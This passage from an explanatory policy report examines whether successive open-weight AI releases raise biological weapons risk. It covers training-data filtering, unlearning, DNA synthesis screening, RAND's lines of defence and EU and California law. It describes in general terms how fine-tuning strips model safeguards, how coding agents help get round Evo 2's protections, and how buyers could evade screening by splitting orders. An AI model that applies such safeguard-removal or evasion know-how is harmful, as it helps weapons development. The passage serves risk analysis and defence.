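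The same pattern appears in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, which describes experiments with Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic data. The researchers found that AI coding agents lower the skill a person needs to get round the protections Evo 2's developers built in. They shared the result because they judged the actual risk from their modified Evo 2 to be low, given that other public biology models already outperform it. This is a marginal-risk argument with a moving baseline, and GovAI itself has published some of the best criticism of such arguments. The argument is reasonable for a single experiment, which shows how hard the moving baseline is to avoid in practice.

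Biology tools are improving too, so a count of language models alone would miss part of the total. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), scientists showed in 2026 that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says she worries more about open tools and data from universities than about those that drug companies keep to themselves.

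### From greater capability to greater risk

Successive releases are good evidence that open models have become much more capable, and fair evidence that this includes biology. The releases do not show that a biological attack has become more likely, because the number of people who want to attack, the difficulty of laboratory work and the supply of materials may have stayed the same while test scores rose.

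The outside evaluations of open models by CAISI and RAND do not describe any biological attack carried out with one, but this is weak evidence that the risk has not risen. If someone attempted an attack once every two years on average, and open models had raised the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, the chance of a year without a successful attack would fall only from 99.5% to 98.5%. Such a year is therefore almost as likely if the risk has tripled as if it has not changed. Failed attempts would be more informative, but a developer of open weights has no record of what people ask on their own machines.

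Some researchers think the danger predates most of these models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' answers to argue that AI models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The Active Site trial is evidence against a strong version of this claim, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about people with some training, who could recognise a model's errors.

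Guerra's team found open models very capable, but she takes a more cautious view than Brent and McKelvey. She told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and in her interview with RAND she described getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. If a later step stops nearly everyone, open models could improve for years without adding much risk. But if models begin to help with that step too, improvements that previously made little difference could quickly start to matter.

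## What could keep the total risk from rising

Developers can reduce the risk that each open model release adds by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Governments and suppliers of biological materials can reduce the existing risk through better defences. But a long series of small increases can still raise the total risk despite both efforts, unless some rule requires that the total be tracked.

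### Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data

An open model's refusals are easy to remove because the hazardous knowledge they withhold is still in the weights. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences available for open weights.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test the idea. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers trained some models on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents on subjects relevant to biological threats. To find these documents, they flagged suspicious ones with a list of terms, which took little computation, and could then check those more closely with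 a trained classifier.

The filtered models did much worse on questions meant to approximate dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects. To imitate a misuser, they then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as the older methods did.

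This is a big improvement on refusals, but the attack was modest. It used three hundred million tokens, about 0.05% of the models' original training data. OpenAI's hypothetical misuser of gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget and could afford far more training. Collecting enough good specialist text would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

OpenAI, by contrast, saw no benefit from halving the biology data for gpt-oss. The results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, while the half that OpenAI kept may still contain most of the facts in the half it removed. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their training data, whereas OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which differs in other ways too. Size could also matter, since the larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues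 trained, and a bigger model may be able to infer some of the filtered material from neighbouring subjects.

Another possible reason is that OpenAI's model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a capable model can still explain a document it wasn't trained on. As more people use AI agents that search the web, filtering will protect less unless the information is also hard to find.

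Developers also don't know exactly what to filter because, as Tse and colleagues note, researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. The gap is serious for biology because the Active Site trial suggests that novices need help with ordinary laboratory problems. A filter aimed at weapons would leave most ordinary laboratory knowledge in place, but removing all laboratory biology would make the model much less useful to medical researchers.

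Even a perfect filter affects only the developer's own model. Suppose twelve open releases would each raise the risk by 10%, taking a risk index from 100 to 314. If every second developer filters its model so well that it adds no risk, the index might reach only 177. But if the other developers keep improving their models at the old pace, each of those models adds two releases' worth of risk and the index still reaches 314. Filtering can hold the total down only if nearly all developers of strong open models do it.

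### Safeguards that survive modification

Some researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply in a model that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new one. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes this research as promising but so far difficult to do robustly.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model is difficult. In "unlearning", a developer trains the model to forget the knowledge, and the model then fails questions about it. Later tests found that the knowledge was often still recoverable, in some cases after a small amount of further training on unrelated material. Even when the knowledge is truly gone, a user can supply it again in a prompt, as they can with a model trained on filtered data.

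Tests can also lead a developer to overestimate a safeguard's strength by a wide margin, because a safeguard that withstands one team's attempts to defeat it may fail as soon as someone changes the method slightly. The stakes rise with model size. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a protected model and one with its safeguards removed is wider in larger models.

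A newer approach puts certain knowledge in a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can leave that part out of the public version. This might let vetted biologists use the complete model while everyone else downloads the reduced one. Researchers have demonstrated this approach only at small scale.

Steph Guerra, who led RAND's tests of open models, says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve tamper-resistant safeguards, and adds that closed models can be tampered with too. For now, a developer of open weights should estimate a model's risk as if it would never refuse a request. Simple safeguards are still worth including because they prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or persistence, but they can't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without them.

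### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Safeguards introduced after a model is public have to target the other steps needed for an attack. DNA synthesis is an attractive place to start because laboratories commonly order genetic material from specialist companies. When a customer submits a sequence, the company can compare it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

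Screening has support from people who disagree about open weights. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for legislation to require screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Supporting such a rule is easier for the AI companies than for the DNA makers, who would bear most of its cost.

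A US government framework from April 2024 had already required laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. They were still working on the replacement as the old framework's next stage approached. From 13 October 2026, that stage would have required companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

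The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its main provisions. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The 2024 framework at first used a window of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers must also check who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years.

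The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

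The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a large gap, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, which is simpler than running two systems. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut those that do. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

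Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split an order across suppliers so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

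American rules don't bind foreign suppliers, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the size of the American market could still spread screening abroad, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. These standards wouldn't reach a small supplier that sells only in its own country, which is why ChinaTalk wants screening on the agenda for talks between the American and Chinese governments.

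AI could also weaken screening. A list of known dangerous sequences cannot catch a newly designed organism. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* considers such designs well beyond today's most advanced AI systems but warns that efforts to expand the lists could quickly fall behind. The danger comes mostly from experts using biological design tools. Screening for resemblance to known threats should catch a novice who follows a chatbot's advice and orders sequences from a known pathogen.

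### RAND's four lines of defence

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a 2026 RAND study led by Guerra, includes nine measures by Axios's count. In an interview with RAND, Guerra grouped the strategy into four lines of defence, which open weights affect very differently.

| Line of defence | Example | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information | Model safeguards, and access to powerful tools for approved scientists | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody approves who downloads the model |
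| Keeping materials from attackers | Screening of DNA orders | Nothing directly |
| Detecting misuse early | Real-time monitoring | The developer can't see how people use the model, but others can still watch for suspicious purchases and outbreaks |
| Responding to an attack and finding who did it | Rapid response, and tracing an agent to its source | Nothing directly |

Publishing the weights therefore gives up most of one line of defense and part of another, which makes the remaining ones more important. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends better disease surveillance and stronger enforcement of existing controls on materials, alongside measures aimed at AI models. Better surveillance and enforcement would be useful even if nobody misused a language model.

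The defences also act on different parts of the risk. Language models mainly raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. DNA screening lowers that chance, while faster vaccines and better-prepared hospitals reduce the harm. The threat of getting caught may reduce the number of people who try. Guerra thinks this threat might restrain a state with a weapons programme, which model safeguards would not slow down.

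If investigators trace an attack to its source, a government has much more to lose than a lone attacker who expects to die or a cult that wants the world to end. The Belfer Center proposes "deterrence by resilience", which means preparing well enough that attackers doubt an attack would succeed or spread. This could discourage people who don't fear punishment but don't want to fail, and the preparations would still save lives if an attack happened anyway.

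### How fast defences would have to improve

Because an attacker needs both knowledge and materials, better screening can offset better advice from a model. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of success at the other stages, and screening stops half of those who would otherwise have got the materials, the overall chance of success does not change. To offset a second doubling, screening would have to stop three quarters of them. The table assumes that there was no screening at first and that nothing else changes.

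| Rise in the chance of success at the other stages | Share of attempts that screening must stop to keep the risk level |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 8 times | 88% |
| 16 times | 94% |

Each time models double someone's chance of success at the other stages, screening must halve the share of attempts that get through to keep the total risk from rising. Halving it becomes harder as the remaining gaps get smaller and more obscure, but the number of doublings is limited because a chance of success can't exceed 100%. Someone who already has a 50% chance at the other stages can double it only once. Models have much more room to improve the chances of a novice who starts at 1%.

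The funder Sentinel Bio's targets show what good screening might look like. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and a person who chose a supplier at random would get through about 28% of the time.

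Compared with no screening, that improvement would offset about thirteen releases that each raise the risk by 10%. But many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. If screening now stops half of all attempts, raising that share to 72% would offset only about six such releases. At the recent pace of open model releases, six could come out in a year or less, although nobody knows whether real releases raise the risk by anything close to 10%.

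Repeated attempts would weaken the defence further. Someone who tried three suppliers at random would have about a 63% chance of finding one that missed the order, and someone who knew which companies don't screen would always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore want enough secrecy that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are lax. Reporting refused orders also matters, because a visit from the police could stop someone from trying another supplier.

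Defences may also be slower to improve than attacks. A RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, compared attackers and defenders in biology on five broad points and found that four favoured the attacker. This is reason to doubt that defences will keep pace by themselves, but the study describes today's balance, which public spending could change.

To show that defences are keeping pace, researchers would need to measure repeatedly, against the same starting date, how well screening works and how much the newest open models help people at the stages screening doesn't affect. NIST's tests could provide the screening measure if it sends suppliers comparable disguised orders each year and publishes the overall detection rate without naming the companies that failed. If the share of dangerous orders that get through falls by half while novices' success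 in trials rises by a fifth, the combined risk has gone down. Counting new laws or suppliers that promise to screen would not show this.

### Rules that count the total

Filtering and screening can slow or reverse the rise in risk, but neither provides a rule for when to stop publishing stronger models. Four proposals address that rule, and they differ in how strictly they would limit the total risk.

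Chen and Alaga, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, ask developers to declare their baseline and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. Declaring a baseline would take little effort and would be useful. If a developer reported "4 more novices in 100 than with the last model, 20 more than in 2023", readers could see the trend without anyone having to accept a particular limit. Preparing to reduce the risk is much harder with open weights, because once they are public, only better defences elsewhere can bring the total down, and an AI company doesn't control those.

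The Frontier Model Forum hopes for common practice across the industry. It suggests that each developer could promise safety standards at least as strict as the current ones in the field, and share enough about its safeguards for others to keep the same promise. This would make a race to the bottom less likely, but it would not stop the gradual rise in total risk, because developers could keep their safeguards as strict as before while their models became more capable. The promise would also do little for open-weight models if users can remove the safeguards.

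The framework from Tse and colleagues ties the amount of testing to a model's distance from the best closed models. It gives no figure for "well below" the frontier, so suppose it means 20 points on some index of ability and the best closed model gains 15 points a year.

| Year | Best closed model | Strongest open model that needs only light measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 115 | 95 |
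| 2 | 130 | 110 |
| 3 | 145 | 125 |

The cut-off for a simplified evaluation rises at the same rate as the frontier, whatever margin the developers choose. By the second year, an open model stronger than any that existed at the start needs only a simplified evaluation. If open models stay the same distance behind closed ones, they could qualify for light measures forever while their abilities keep growing.

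Closed models are also a poor baseline for what a misuser can already do, because their developers can refuse requests and ban accounts. Comparing a new open model with the best existing open model would at least measure the added risk correctly.

Other parts of the same framework could limit the total risk. Tse and colleagues want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers lose control of open models. They recommend that models in the middle of their risk scale be released in stages or only to approved users. Their test for crossing a threshold compares the danger with what society can absorb, so in principle it doesn't depend on the abilities of frontier models. Developers could make their testing consistent with this by basing the amount of testing on a model's ability on a fixed scale, and raising the scale only when there is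 evidence that defences have improved.

*Beyond the Binary*, by three authors from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says developers should have to show credible evidence that a model's risks can be managed before releasing it openly. It notes that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A shared standard of proof would fix that, but it would need someone with the authority to apply it and a baseline for judging the evidence.

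### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt them. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition changes as the most advanced models improve, much as the testing levels of Tse and colleagues do, so a given level of ability could qualify one year and not the next.

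The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training exceeded a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. The larger gpt-oss model probably fell below this threshold. Its training took 2.1 million chip hours, which comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations even at a chip's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and a developer cannot assume that a model is harmless just because its training used little computing power.

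Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories define their own risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, decide which levels are acceptable, and commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. For biological weapons, they consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, but the Code sets no baseline year for the comparison. Each company judges the risks from its own model, and nobody has to add up the risks across companies.

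Tse and colleagues point out that someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly affects its capabilities or systemic risk. This could discourage a company from publishing a version without safeguards, but it will hardly deter an anonymous user from doing the same.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to stating a baseline. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by pointing to a rival's open model, as it could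 under a moving baseline.

California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their assessments, but it does not cap the risk, because developers choose their own thresholds. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least thirteen times the computing used to train the larger gpt-oss model.
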